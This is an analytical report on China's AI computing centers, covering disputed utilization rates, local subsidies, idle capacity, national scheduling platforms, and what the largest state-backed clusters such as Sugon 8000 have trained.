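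Elsewhere, many cities offer companies "computing vouchers" that cover part of the bill for renting cards. Reporters from Outlook, a weekly magazine of the state news agency Xinhua, investigated these subsidies in spring 2026 for *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026). Some leading cities in the Yangtze delta cover up to 50 percent of the bill. One southern city gives a single company up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in a northeastern provincial capital.

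The vouchers make rental rates harder to interpret, because a center may be full only while the government pays half the price. Some companies also open local branches just to collect the money. In one manufacturing city in the delta, officials copied their neighbors' voucher program although local companies needed little computing power, and some of the vouchers went unclaimed.

Outlook also mentions a large center where local demand is less than a third of capacity. That isn't a utilization rate, since the center could have customers elsewhere. But a government that builds a center to attract companies to its city usually wants local customers.

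High use wouldn't necessarily make a center profitable. The head of one local state company told the reporters that officials wanted cheap computing power to attract businesses, and that private operators refused to supply it at that price. His company did supply it, but its income covered only running costs, not equipment depreciation. Uncovered depreciation is a large loss for a center full of AI cards, which lose value quickly. It is therefore hard to tell from the share of capacity rented out, without the price, whether anyone would have built the center for commercial reasons.

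CAICT also acknowledged in its November 2025 report that the load on AI computing facilities varies widely. It wrote that centers led by local governments or state-owned companies most need to improve their value to the economy, but it did not say that those centers have the lowest load. CAICT also criticized a habit of putting construction ahead of operation. Because the institute usually promotes these centers, its criticism carries more weight than a competitor's would.

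### Centers that report high use

Some local centers are apparently well used. The Ningbo Artificial Intelligence Supercomputing Center, south of Shanghai, has had a usage rate of over 80 percent since it opened in January 2023, according to CAICT. By the time of CAICT's report, it had served more than 40 organizations and run over 10,000 jobs, or about ten a day. Ningbo also offers conventional supercomputing, which brings in other customers, such as research institutes running large simulations. A center with only AI cards may find it hard to match Ningbo's usage rate.

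The other example is a county-level center in Lichuan, in the mountains of central China. Its operator installed a model from the Chinese company iFlytek in 2024 and all versions of DeepSeek's models by February 2025. It offered them for uses such as tourism, schools, hospitals and government offices. CAICT reports that the "fill rate", which could refer to rented cards or to installed equipment, passed 80 percent within three months of launch. It isn't clear whether "launch" means when the center opened or when the new service started.

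Lichuan is still a useful counterexample, because one would expect a center in a small, remote place to stand empty. Its operator sold access to finished models instead of leaving customers to set up bare cards, so even a small customer could start quickly. However, the report doesn't give the center's size, and a small center is much easier to fill than a large one.

CAICT chose Lichuan as one of its model projects for 2025 and presents Ningbo as a success story. Both figures probably come from the operators, and centers with low use have no reason to publish theirs. The two cases show that local centers can attract customers, but not how many do.

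Most centers that CAICT praises publish customer numbers, not usage rates. Dalian, for example, has served 174 research teams and 55 companies, and Hangzhou has served more than 500 local companies and universities. A customer who ran one test job two years ago may count as much as one who rents a hundred cards every day, so these numbers don't help estimate how much of the time the cards are in use.

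Sales figures are more informative. Wuxi's 20-center platform, which has 3,555 PFLOPS, has served 17 companies and taken in 23.99 million yuan, according to CAICT. At Denain and Wu's H800 prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for about 1 PFLOPS, and 7 yuan to the dollar, renting out the whole pool for a year would bring in about 330 million to 650 million yuan. The platform's sales equal 4 to 7 percent of that.

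The true rental rate of the 20 centers is probably higher. Domestic cards may rent for less per PFLOPS than an H800, and the centers can also sell capacity outside the platform. CAICT doesn't state how long the platform took to earn the money. If it took six months, the annual share would double. Even so, the platform had sold only a small part of the capacity it advertised.

### Signs of shortage

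Some local centers were looking for customers while some buyers couldn't get enough computing power. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) describes a widening gap in the market as demand grows. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to Wallstreetcn. In 2026 large internet companies were still seeking H200s and ordering millions of weaker graphics cards as substitutes.

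These purchases make it very unlikely that most of China's total capacity was idle, because the same companies own a large part of it and would hardly have kept buying so many chips if their existing ones were unused. The reports of idle centers could still be true, because small, scattered pools of chips can't replace one large cluster.

The use of AI models provides a rough check. Chinese models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Outlook. Running a model takes about two operations for each parameter that a token uses. If DeepSeek's two V4 models, which use 13 billion and 49 billion parameters per token, are typical, that volume requires about 42 to 159 EFLOPS of useful arithmetic, or 2 to 8 percent of the 1,882 EFLOPS that MIIT counted at the end of March.

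Cards run well below their peak speed during inference. At 20 percent of peak, inference would keep 11 to 42 percent of the national capacity busy around the clock. Training and the spare cards that operators need for the busiest hours would add to that. The share could be lower because some of the tokens may be processed on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and because operators can reduce computation by storing results for text that users send repeatedly. The estimate is too rough to give a national utilization rate. It suggests, however, that by 2026 inference alone could occupy a substantial part of China's cards, though not necessarily those in local centers.

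### Does the 80 percent figure describe 2026?

The table sorts the main published figures by what they probably measure.

| Figure | Probable measure | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% used | Rack occupancy | June 2026 | All computing facilities |
| "Only 30%" used | MFU or busy time | By January 2025 | China as a whole |
| Up to 80% unused | Cards without customers or not installed | December 2024 to March 2025 | Newly built capacity |
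| 20–30% used | Undefined | July 2025 | Data centers for computing, not only AI |
| Under 50% and about 30% used | Rental rate or busy time | 2026 | Individual accounts from Inner Mongolia |
| Under 20% used | Rental rate or busy time | 2026 | A mixed-chip pool in Inner Mongolia |
| Over 80% used | Rental rate or busy time | January 2023 to late 2025 | Ningbo center |
| Over 80% filled | Rental rate or installed equipment | 2025 | Lichuan center |

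None of these figures comes from a representative sample of AI centers. MIIT's figure, the only one with national coverage and a clear definition, is for racks. Local officials who spoke to Outlook asked the central government for regular monitoring of how much computing power is in use, which suggests that they also lack reliable figures.

The 80 percent figure probably never represented China's AI capacity as a whole, and by 2026 it was also out of date because so much capacity was new. MIIT counted 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 and 2,592 in September 2026. If 80 percent of the June 2025 capacity had stayed idle, that would be about a quarter of the September 2026 total. For the figure to hold nationwide, the capacity added between those dates would have to be just as idle, while the largest companies were competing for chips.

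Local state-backed centers appear to use less of their capacity than the national average, though rates vary widely. Based on the Inner Mongolia accounts, centers with few customers could plausibly be using 20 to 50 percent, and mixed-chip pools can be lower still. Well-run centers with a clear group of users, such as Ningbo's, may exceed 80 percent.

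## Why did many centers built in 2023 and 2024 stand idle, and can national scheduling fill them?

Complaints about idle AI centers began early in the building boom. Data Center Knowledge reported that a Chinese trade publication wrote in late 2023 that the market had "blindly advanced" construction and overestimated demand. Servers already stood idle and some centers had closed. Pan reported that in April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, a government research body, warned that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans.

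The glut must have begun with how local governments and investors planned the centers. Sixth Tone puts much of the blame on DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched a leading American one with far less computing. R1 may have made the glut worse, but DeepSeek released it in January 2025, more than a year after the first complaints about idle centers.

### Why local governments built

An employee of a Chinese AI chip startup told Pan that provincial governments supported new centers to stimulate the local economy and gave little thought to how the centers would operate. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* also cites the slump in real estate after 2020 as a motive. Land sales had been a major source of income for local governments, so they had good reason to look for another kind of investment. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders also expected government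 bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing power (Malay Mail).

The best evidence of why officials wanted these centers comes from Outlook's interviews in 2026, because some interviewees worked for local governments or ran such centers. Officials in the Yangtze delta were afraid of falling behind neighboring cities, and one local state company's center was meant to attract businesses. The interviews don't show that anyone won a promotion by building a center.

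Jixi's 14 billion yuan deal for an all-Chinese center shows how ambitious the plans became. Jixi is a traditional coal-mining city in the northeast, and its partner was a construction company from Hainan, at the other end of the country. The planned sum is more than half of all the state investment that Reuters found in procurement documents for 2024. Pan described the project only five months after the signing, so it is evidence of how cities planned, but not a proven case of an idle center.

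Some investors may have been more interested in subsidies, land or cheap power than in computing. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* lists real-estate speculators among the builders and says many chose remote sites for their cheaper electricity. No one has counted how many investors had these motives.

Cheap power alone is a weak reason to build an AI center in a remote place. Data Center Knowledge cites an estimate that a center with 1,250 servers costs up to 1 billion yuan a year to run, mostly for power and depreciation. At eight cards per server, that is up to 100,000 yuan per card. If each card, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts continuously, a center in Inner Mongolia would save about 5,000 yuan per card each year compared with one in the east, at the prices in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital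 economy*. That is 5 percent of the 100,000 yuan, and the center would lose the whole saving if it rented out its cards 57 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

### Inexperience, size and distance

Many of the companies that invested in AI centers had little technical or market experience, according to Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack*. They also had little room for mistakes. Running a card costs an estimated 100,000 yuan a year, or about $1.60 an hour. At $3.00 an hour, the highest H800 price that Denain and Wu assume, a center would have to rent out its cards more than half the time to break even. At $1.50 an hour, it would lose money even if all its cards were always rented.

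Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told Pan that the idle government-backed centers tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Hong Rui's account of small pools that large customers didn't want supports Fang's point about size.

Distance is a less convincing cause. Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu, had no large server halls when the government chose it as a hub site in 2021. *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that it had more than 110,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2025 and describes China Mobile's servers there as running at full capacity, though this is a reporter's impression in an official newspaper rather than a measurement. China Mobile also has customers all over the country, so it can send work to Qingyang that a city company would have to find for itself.

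The small center in Lichuan overcame its remote location differently, by serving a nearby user. According to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026), a satellite company built a ground station in a nearby township and processes its data at the center. Remoteness therefore seems to hurt a center most when it is also small and has no specific group of users.

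### Unwanted chips and fewer developers

Centers with domestic chips couldn't easily serve customers whose programs needed Nvidia's software. Many centers were also outdated before they were fully operational, according to Tom's Hardware.

Tencent's chip shortage is indirect evidence that the available capacity didn't suit large buyers. In 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that the company had long been short of computing power. Its capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target because Tencent couldn't buy enough chips. A company with that budget and its own engineers could have found and rented idle local centers if they had met its needs. Tencent may prefer to own its chips, but its shortage suggests that a lack of publicity wasn't the only reason the centers stood idle.

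The market for pre-training also shrank. Sixth Tone, citing the Economic Observer, reported that 144 companies had registered in 2024 to develop large language models, and that only 10 percent of them, or about 14, were still investing in large-scale training. Most of the others were adapting existing models.

Meanwhile, demand for inference grew. According to CCPIT, Chinese companies registered 446 generative AI services in 2025, bringing the total to 748. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) puts training at over 70 percent of demand for computing power and predicts that inference will exceed 70 percent in the future. A footnote in the report cites an IDC forecast that inference would already make up 72.6 percent of China's AI computing by 2025. The two forecasts differ on timing, but in both, inference overtakes training. A center that had bought expensive equipment for pre-training therefore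 had fewer potential customers for it each year.

### Which causes can new demand cure?

More demand would help with some of these problems, but others come from the hardware, and owners can fix those only by buying new equipment.

| Cause | Would more demand help? | Would a scheduling platform help? |
|---|---|---|
| Built ahead of demand | Yes | Yes, by finding customers sooner |
| Inexperienced owner | Partly | Partly, but someone still has to run the cards well |
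| Far from users | Yes, for jobs that can wait | Yes, for the same jobs |
| Fewer companies that pre-train | Yes, if the center can switch to inference | Partly |
| Too few cards in one cluster | Only for small jobs | Only for small jobs |
| Unwanted or outdated chips | Only while better chips are scarce | Rarely, because programs must still suit the chips |

China's daily use of AI models grew about 1,400-fold, from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Outlook. If a center built in 2023 is still nearly empty despite this growth, the problem is probably its equipment, price or service.

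Sixth Tone makes a more hopeful comparison, to the "dark fiber" of the late 1990s, when American companies laid far more optical cable than anyone needed. By some estimates, 85 to 95 percent of it lay unused for years before it became cheap infrastructure for companies such as Google and Netflix. The comparison works for a center's building, power supply and network connection, which will be useful for decades, but not for its AI cards. Fiber keeps its value while unused, and new equipment at each end can make it faster. A card from 2023 competes with better cards every year and may be obsolete by the time demand returns.

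### Cancellations, reviews and vouchers

Reuters counted over 100 project cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, or about 67 a year, compared with 11 in 2023. Part of this sixfold rise may reflect the larger number of projects, because state investment in such centers grew tenfold between 2023 and 2024. The state kept building in 2025, though most of that year's investment up to July went to Xinjiang.

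The national planning commission began a nationwide review of the sector in early 2025. According to Malay Mail, it examined projects planned after 20 March more strictly and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the rules told Reuters that new projects needed a contract with a buyer for the computing power and had to meet a minimum utilization rate, but didn't give the thresholds. Requiring a signed contract is a sensible test of demand because someone other than the builder must want the capacity, but the test doesn't work if the same city owns both the builder and the buyer.

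Some places have found ways around the limits. Outlook describes local governments that let a private company lead the project. The company builds some of the capacity, leases the rest and helps attract other businesses. Elsewhere, a state company buys servers and offers computing power locally without formally building a center. The head of one state company said openly that this avoided the central government's informal guidance and put less strain on cash flow. A review of construction projects could miss capacity that owners acquire this way.

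Computing vouchers subsidize customers to raise demand, but they are small compared with the capacity. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to 廉 (2026). The city has about 120,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity. At $1.50 an hour per PFLOPS and 7 yuan to the dollar, vouchers that cover half the bill would support about 1,100 PFLOPS for a year, less than 1 percent of the city's capacity. If local cards rented for a quarter of that price, the share would still be under 4 percent.

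Vouchers may help a startup, but they can't fill a hub. They also go to users rather than centers, so the state company head who told Outlook that his depreciation wasn't covered received nothing from them directly. A chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai told the magazine it cared more about the local industry and the chance to test its products than about computing subsidies.

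### How a scheduling platform works

The national computing network is the government's larger answer to idle capacity. People's Daily explains that, unlike a power grid, it doesn't transmit the thing it supplies. It sends data and programs to a center that has free cards, and the results come back. The process has six steps:

1. The owner registers the center. Shanghai's 2026 call for computing partners requires suppliers to report the type and amount of their capacity, connect to the city's platforms and provide a stable service. Under Shanghai's rules for industry nodes, a national node issues unique identifiers for the capacity. CAICT compares such an identifier to a web address, which includes the location and specifications of the cards.
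2. The platform monitors the center. It collects data on the cards and on how busy they are, so that it doesn't send work to a center that is full.
3. The platform matches a job to a center. The customer states what the job needs, and the software compares chips, price, location and network connections. Shenzhen's city platform does this across more than 130 pools in different parts of the country.
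4. The customer's data travels to the center. Ten terabytes would take a little over two hours on a line of 10 gigabits a second.
5. The center runs the job, usually in a container, a package that holds the program and the other software it needs. This works without further effort only if the program suits the center's chips.
6. The platform measures the use, for instance in card-hours or tokens, and settles the payment between the customer and the center.

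The system works for at least some AI training. CAICT reports that a startup that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a large model on cards in Guizhou through the Shenzhen platform. The report doesn't give the model's size or the number of cards. This arrangement runs the whole job in one place, which is much easier than training one model across several sites.

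### How much capacity the platforms reach

Official announcements often say that capacity is "connected", which may mean only that a platform receives data about it. Capacity is schedulable if the platform can also assign jobs to it, and scheduled when a customer's job runs there.

In CAICT's account of a platform in Sichuan, the first stage, called shallow access, lets the platform identify and monitor a supplier's cards. Deep access also lets it start and cancel a customer's service on them. China Mobile connected more than 540 PFLOPS in the province for monitoring and gave the platform deep access to its public cloud. By the time of the report, the joint online shop had supported orders from just over ten customers.

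Two central agencies run separate national platforms. The table shows their reach.

| Platform | Date | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,129 facilities monitored; 110,000 PFLOPS schedulable |
| National Data Administration | June 2026 | 1.37 million PFLOPS monitored |
| National Data Administration | August 2026 | 1.45 million PFLOPS monitored; over 20 scheduling operators |
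| MIIT | August 2025 | 10 provinces connected |
| MIIT | September 2026 | 31 provinces connected; over 200 suppliers and 2,000 products |

CCTV reported the National Data Administration's figure of 1.45 million PFLOPS, and 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) relayed the report on 28 August. The Chinese text describes this capacity as within the scope of monitoring, without stating that anyone can schedule it. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) says more loosely that the platform "is connected to" about 70 percent of the country's intelligent computing resources.

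Building has outpaced monitoring. People's Daily put the monitored share at 72 percent in June. By late August the monitored amount had grown 6 percent, but it equaled only 59 percent of the total for the end of July.

The schedulable amount is far smaller. At the end of 2025 it was 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 percent of the national total. Even if all of those cards had been idle and the platform had filled them, the share of national capacity in use would have risen by only about 7 percentage points. The schedulable amount has probably grown since, because more than 20 scheduling operators joined in August 2026, but the announcement includes no new figure.

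The newspaper 人民邮电报 (2026) reports that the online "computing supermarket" on MIIT's platform has over 10,000 registered business users and offers more than 300 AI models. These figures show interest, but a registered user may never have bought anything. The two agencies' figures can't be added together, because the same center may belong to both platforms, as well as to one run by a city or telecom carrier.

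The strongest claims of success concern a third system, the national supercomputing internet. 环球网 reports that the system delivered 10 billion core-hours in 2024 and that the utilization of connected centers rose by an average of 40 percent. A core-hour is one hour of work by one core of an ordinary processor, so the first figure is weak evidence of how much AI cards were used. The second figure is ambiguous. A center that started at 30 percent utilization would now be at 42 percent if the rise is relative, or at 70 percent if it is in percentage points.

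In *织就算力一张网* (2026), Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, claimed a still larger improvement. He said that scheduling between centers had raised utilization across the network from under 50 percent to full load. Sugon sells this kind of equipment. A large network also can't stay completely full for long, because operators need spare machines for faults and busy hours. The claim may be true of a particular period, but it is poor evidence that scheduling could fill a small local center.

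### Why jobs don't move easily

In 2026 the Economic Observer described three obstacles to moving work between centers: the cost of converting programs to other chips, limits on moving data between provinces, and payments that take two to three months to settle.

Conversion costs matter most for small customers. Suppose a company rents 100 cards for a month at 11 yuan per card-hour, which costs about 800,000 yuan. An idle center that offers the same speed for 30 percent less would save it about 240,000 yuan. But if the center uses a different maker's chips, adapting and testing the company's program could take a few engineers months and use up the whole saving. A customer with years of steady work could spread that cost over many jobs.

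Limits on moving data can rule out a distant center, whatever its price. They are likely to affect hospitals, banks and government offices most, and these are among the customers that local centers hope to serve. A center benefits from the limits when its own city has such customers. If the city has none, a national platform can't easily bring in such work from elsewhere.

Slow settlement is a problem for an owner short of cash. A center that sold 1 billion yuan of computing a year through a platform would always be owed about 170 million to 250 million yuan. A telecom carrier can wait for that money, but a city company that barely covers its running costs may prefer to sign one local tenant at a lower price.

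Long-distance lines, by contrast, have become affordable. Fang Lei of the computing company Jiuzhang told China Securities Journal that a line that could once cost over 1 million yuan a year to rent now costs 200,000 to 300,000. For a customer with 100 cards at 100,000 yuan each per year, the line adds only 2 to 3 percent to the bill.

Fang also questions whether providers should do the scheduling. He expects customers to build their own systems for dividing work among suppliers, because they care most about the cost. Chen Yili of CAICT favors a more centralized system. He told an industry conference in 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", and that users would only have to say how much computing and network capacity they need, not which chips. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that it was still undecided whether the network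 needs a single scheduling authority and how its members should share the income.

The technology for Chen's plan is also young. One task in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) was to build a system that schedules jobs across different chips and sites. The system had to manage at least five centers by 2026 and be shown to work in two industries, a modest target for a country with hundreds of AI centers. The ministry's 2025 interconnection plan aims to connect most public computing capacity under common standards by 2028. In January 2026, CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026) still described capacity as hard to find, hard to move work to and hard to use well.

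Even a perfect scheduling platform would face a selection problem, because empty centers have much more to gain from joining than centers already full of paying customers. The pool may therefore contain a large share of the cards that customers have already turned down. Scheduling can help a sound center that isn't yet well known or whose customers use it only during the day, but it won't make 200 old cards attractive to a company that needs 10,000 new ones.

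### Is the new race to build repeating the error?

The plan to fill existing centers is also leading companies to build new ones. The Economic Observer found that local companies are now building sites for 100,000 cards to secure a place in the national network. The first cluster of that size to use only domestic chips opened in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*.

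Local governments have set targets to match. Chongqing's June 2026 plan is to have 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable capacity by 2027, almost as much as the National Data Administration's platform could schedule nationwide at the end of 2025. Qingyang plans 22 new buildings in 2026 and expects to exceed 200,000 PFLOPS by the end of the year, nearly double its capacity a year earlier.

Money is plentiful. Economic Information Daily (2026) reports that Bank of China and its partners have promised the industry at least 300 billion yuan in financing by 2030, including support for at least 100 major AI centers. HK01 reports that an official of the State Information Center expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, mostly from outside the government. *發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍* (黃, 2026) reports that the planning commission says market forces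 will play the decisive role in construction. But a company that builds to win a place in a state network is responding to policy at least as much as to customers.

The new sites avoid the worst mistake of 2023, which was to buy equipment for pre-training in quantities too small for pre-training. They are also opening while Tencent and others can't get enough chips. A large site with one type of card could serve inference customers if no developer wants all of it for training.

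But the motive is similar, and the possible losses are larger. At 100,000 yuan per card per year, a 100,000-card site would cost 10 billion yuan a year to run, so an owner who rented out half the cards at cost would lose 5 billion yuan a year. If only about 14 companies still train large models, and the richest have their own data centers, a few such sites could meet the remaining demand for very large clusters.

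The chip shortage will slow the race. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would fill only 15 sites of this size, even if no other customer received any chips. Some of the planned sites will therefore probably open late, or in stages with different generations of cards. Mixing generations would recreate the divided clusters of the earlier boom on a larger scale. Sites where construction starts without a signed customer are the most likely to repeat the error.

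## What have the largest state-backed clusters trained?

China's largest state-backed clusters have between 10,000 and 100,000 cards each. China Mobile and China Telecom say they have trained large language models on clusters near the lower end of that range. The best documented of these models took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than DeepSeek-V3 but less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, the only cluster with 100,000 cards, opened in July 2026. Its chief designer said that month that no large model could yet run on the whole cluster.

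### The clusters with published figures

Most of the figures for the carriers' clusters come from the carriers themselves. The speeds for Lingang and Sugon 8000 are estimates. Lingang's assumes 10,000 Ascend 910Bs, and Sugon 8000's is explained below.

| Cluster | Owner or builder | Cards | Chips | Peak speed at 16 bits (EFLOPS) | Opened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingang, Shanghai | China Telecom | 10,000 or more | Domestic | about 3.8 | March 2024 | China Telecom |
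| Hohhot | China Mobile | about 20,000 | Mostly domestic | 6.7 | April 2024 | China Mobile |
| Harbin | China Mobile | 18,000 | Domestic, probably 910B | 6.93 | August 2024 | China Mobile, Pan |
| Greater Bay Area hub | China Telecom | about 10,000 | Domestic supernodes | not published | 2026 | HK01 |
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | Sugon | 100,000 | Hygon BW1000 | about 47 | July 2026 | Sugon |

Harbin's 6.93 EFLOPS, divided among 18,000 cards, comes to 385 TFLOPS per card. That is within 3 percent of the 910B's 16-bit peak, so the total is almost certainly a 16-bit figure and the cards are probably 910Bs. Hohhot averages only 335 TFLOPS per card. Because the site also has some foreign cards, a single training run probably can't use all of its 6.7 EFLOPS.

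China Telecom's newest cluster has no published speed, only a forecast. Liu Zhijun, who plans the company's data center in the Greater Bay Area hub, said the cluster would cut the training time of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about half a year, HK01 reports. He didn't say how much text the model would be trained on. If the cards are 910Cs, 10,000 of them at 30 percent MFU would do about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in half a year, nearly four times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. Liu either had a very large run in mind or expected much lower efficiency. A run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take half a year at an MFU of only 8 percent.

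### What counts as a card in Sugon 8000

Sugon 8000 is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, which gives universities, institutes and companies remote access to computing. The Ministry of Science and Technology guided the network's construction, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). Sugon, which built the system, is a listed company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Zhengzhou site had 60,000 cards in April 2026, and Sugon completed the full system on 10 July.

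Sugon doesn't appear to have inflated its card count by counting pieces of silicon instead of whole accelerators. Some accelerators, such as the 910C, contain two large pieces, so counting each piece would double the total. Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware* reports more than 13,000 servers, which would hold about 104,000 accelerators at the usual eight per server.

The remaining details come from research papers. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies the accelerator in Sugon 8000 as Hygon's BW1000, with 64 GB of memory. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper on simulating fusion reactors, uses a machine it calls only "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer". That machine has eight accelerators per server, also with 64 GB each, and a memory bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s.

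The key figure for speed comes from *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The machine used had 5,632 servers with eight accelerators each, or about 45,000 in total. Each accelerator had 64 GB of memory and a 16-bit peak of 470 TFLOPS. The machine may be Sugon 8000, although the paper doesn't use that name. One co-author is Jingde Bu, and an engineer of that name described Sugon 8000 to Chinese state television. The number of accelerators would also fit within the 60,000 in Zhengzhou that April.

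Two other public statements lead to nearly the same total:

| Basis | Calculation | Total (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 470 TFLOPS per accelerator | × 100,000 | 47 |
| Sugon's earlier scaleX cluster, 10,240 cards with over 5 EFLOPS | scaled up to 100,000 cards | at least 49 |
| One second of peak work equals 200 years of calculation by all humanity | 8 billion people, one calculation a second each | about 50 |

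The scaleX figures are from Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster*, and HK01 reported Bu's comparison with humanity. Neither statement specifies the numerical precision, and Bu's figure is a round number for a general audience. But the totals would probably differ from 47 by a factor of two or more at 8 or 32 bits, so the close match suggests that all three refer to 16 bits.

Sugon 8000 has the peak speed of about 48,000 H100s. Each of its cards has a little under half the speed of an H100 and, if *TokaGLINT* describes the same chip, a little over half the memory bandwidth.

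### Training runs on Sugon 8000

Li Bin, a senior vice president of Sugon and the system's chief designer, gave the clearest account of its use for AI. He told China Securities Journal in July 2026 that leading Chinese model companies had completed full pre-training runs on it at the scale of 10,000 cards. The models included a language model and a world model, which learns to predict how a physical scene will change. He did not name the companies or the models, or say how large the models were.

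Li also called it "regrettable" that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said that even a developer with all of them would find it hard to improve its model's performance, and that Sugon still needed to work on the training methods with model developers.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose a developer trains with batches of 25 million tokens, which is already large. Each card would process about 4,200 tokens between exchanges on a 6,000-card cluster but only 250 on a 100,000-card cluster, so the exchanges would take up much more of the time. Faults also become more frequent as cards are added. If each card fails once in five years on average, a run on 100,000 cards would be interrupted about every 26 minutes.

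The network is less of an obstacle than the training methods. *中科曙光万伟：高速互连是破解算力集群规模瓶颈的关键* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Sugon's own network, scaleFabric, can connect up to 114,000 cards directly. Its adapters carry 400 gigabits a second. *TokaGLINT* lists four such links per server, or 25 GB/s per accelerator, the same as the 910B and half as much as the 910C.

The article also says that the network supports three clusters in Zhengzhou with about 10,000 cards each, for a total of 30,000. This probably describes the site in early 2026, because other reports show larger jobs since then. More than 20 applications run on the full system, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*. The ten that Sugon presented in October came from science and engineering. They included a simulation of the evolution of the universe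 and a model of a brain with 100 billion neurons, according to WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026).

A simulation that uses the whole machine is good evidence that the hardware works together, but weaker evidence that it can train a language model. Many simulations divide space into blocks and exchange data mainly between neighboring blocks, while training has to combine results from every copy of the model at each step.

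On most days the machine seems to be shared among many tasks. Xataka reports that it was close to full load with more than 6,000 tasks running at once, an average of about 17 cards per task. One task could have been much larger than the rest, but even a 10,000-card training run would have used a tenth of the system.

### The largest documented AI run

Zhou and colleagues carried out the largest AI training run with published measurements on a machine of this kind. Their model predicts the forces between atoms, and chemists and materials scientists use such models in place of slow quantum calculations. It has 11.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.89 billion at a time, and they trained it on 473 million arrangements of atoms.

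The run used about 45,000 accelerators and reached 1.05 EFLOPS of useful arithmetic, or 35.5 percent of the machine's 32-bit peak. Zhou and colleagues kept over 90 percent of the ideal speedup as they added accelerators. The result shows that a Chinese team can coordinate tens of thousands of domestic accelerators on one model.

But the run was short, so the team didn't have to keep it going through weeks of faults. Zhou and colleagues say their methods cut the training of such models from weeks to hours. Even a full day at the run's speed would come to 9 × 10²² operations, less than a thirtieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. The 35.5 percent also isn't comparable with a language model's MFU, because it is measured against the chip's 32-bit peak. The 16-bit peak is about seven times as high, and the run used 5 percent of it.

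The state supercomputer LineShine in Shenzhen, which uses ordinary processors instead of AI cards, has also been used to train a scientific model. According to Tom's Hardware, it sustained 1.54 EFLOPS at 16 bits, with about 15 percent utilization, while training a 6.3-billion-parameter model that compresses satellite images. Both models are useful to scientists but far smaller than a competitive language model.

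### The 52 facilities with over 10,000 cards

MIIT counted 52 "intelligent computing facilities" with more than 10,000 cards each at the end of June 2026. The count covers such facilities in general, not just state-backed ones, though it is sometimes taken as the number of places where China could train a large model. CCTV News reported it without a list of sites or owners.

Private companies also build clusters this large. Huawei's Horinger site must have far more than 10,000 cards, and the AI company SenseTime plans five clusters of over 10,000 domestic cards each within two years, according to Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026). Nobody outside the ministry can tell how many of the 52 belong to the carriers or to local governments.

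The card count is also a poor measure of speed. Ten thousand of Hygon's older K100 cards have a combined peak of about 0.25 EFLOPS at 16 bits, while ten thousand H100s have 9.9. A site with either set of cards would pass MIIT's threshold, but the K100 site would need about a year at 30 percent MFU to train even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A facility may contain more than one cluster. Zhengzhou apparently had three at an early stage. So if MIIT's list is complete, at most 52 sites had a 10,000-card cluster in June 2026.

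The 52 facilities have at least 520,000 cards in total. If all were 910Bs, they would have about 196 EFLOPS, or 9 percent of the national total. The true share is probably much higher, because Horinger and Zhengzhou alone may have had over 100 EFLOPS. The rest of the capacity is in smaller sites, and a developer would have to combine several of them to train a competitive model.

### China Telecom's Xingchen models

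In September 2024 China Telecom announced a trillion-parameter model in its Xingchen series, which it calls TeleChat in English. The company said it had trained the model on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards, and that this was the first cluster of that size in China to produce a trillion-parameter model.

The announcement didn't include the number of training tokens or how many of the model's trillion parameters are used for each token, so estimates of its training compute could vary widely. Training on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations if the model uses all its parameters for each token, or 3 × 10²⁴ if it uses 50 billion.

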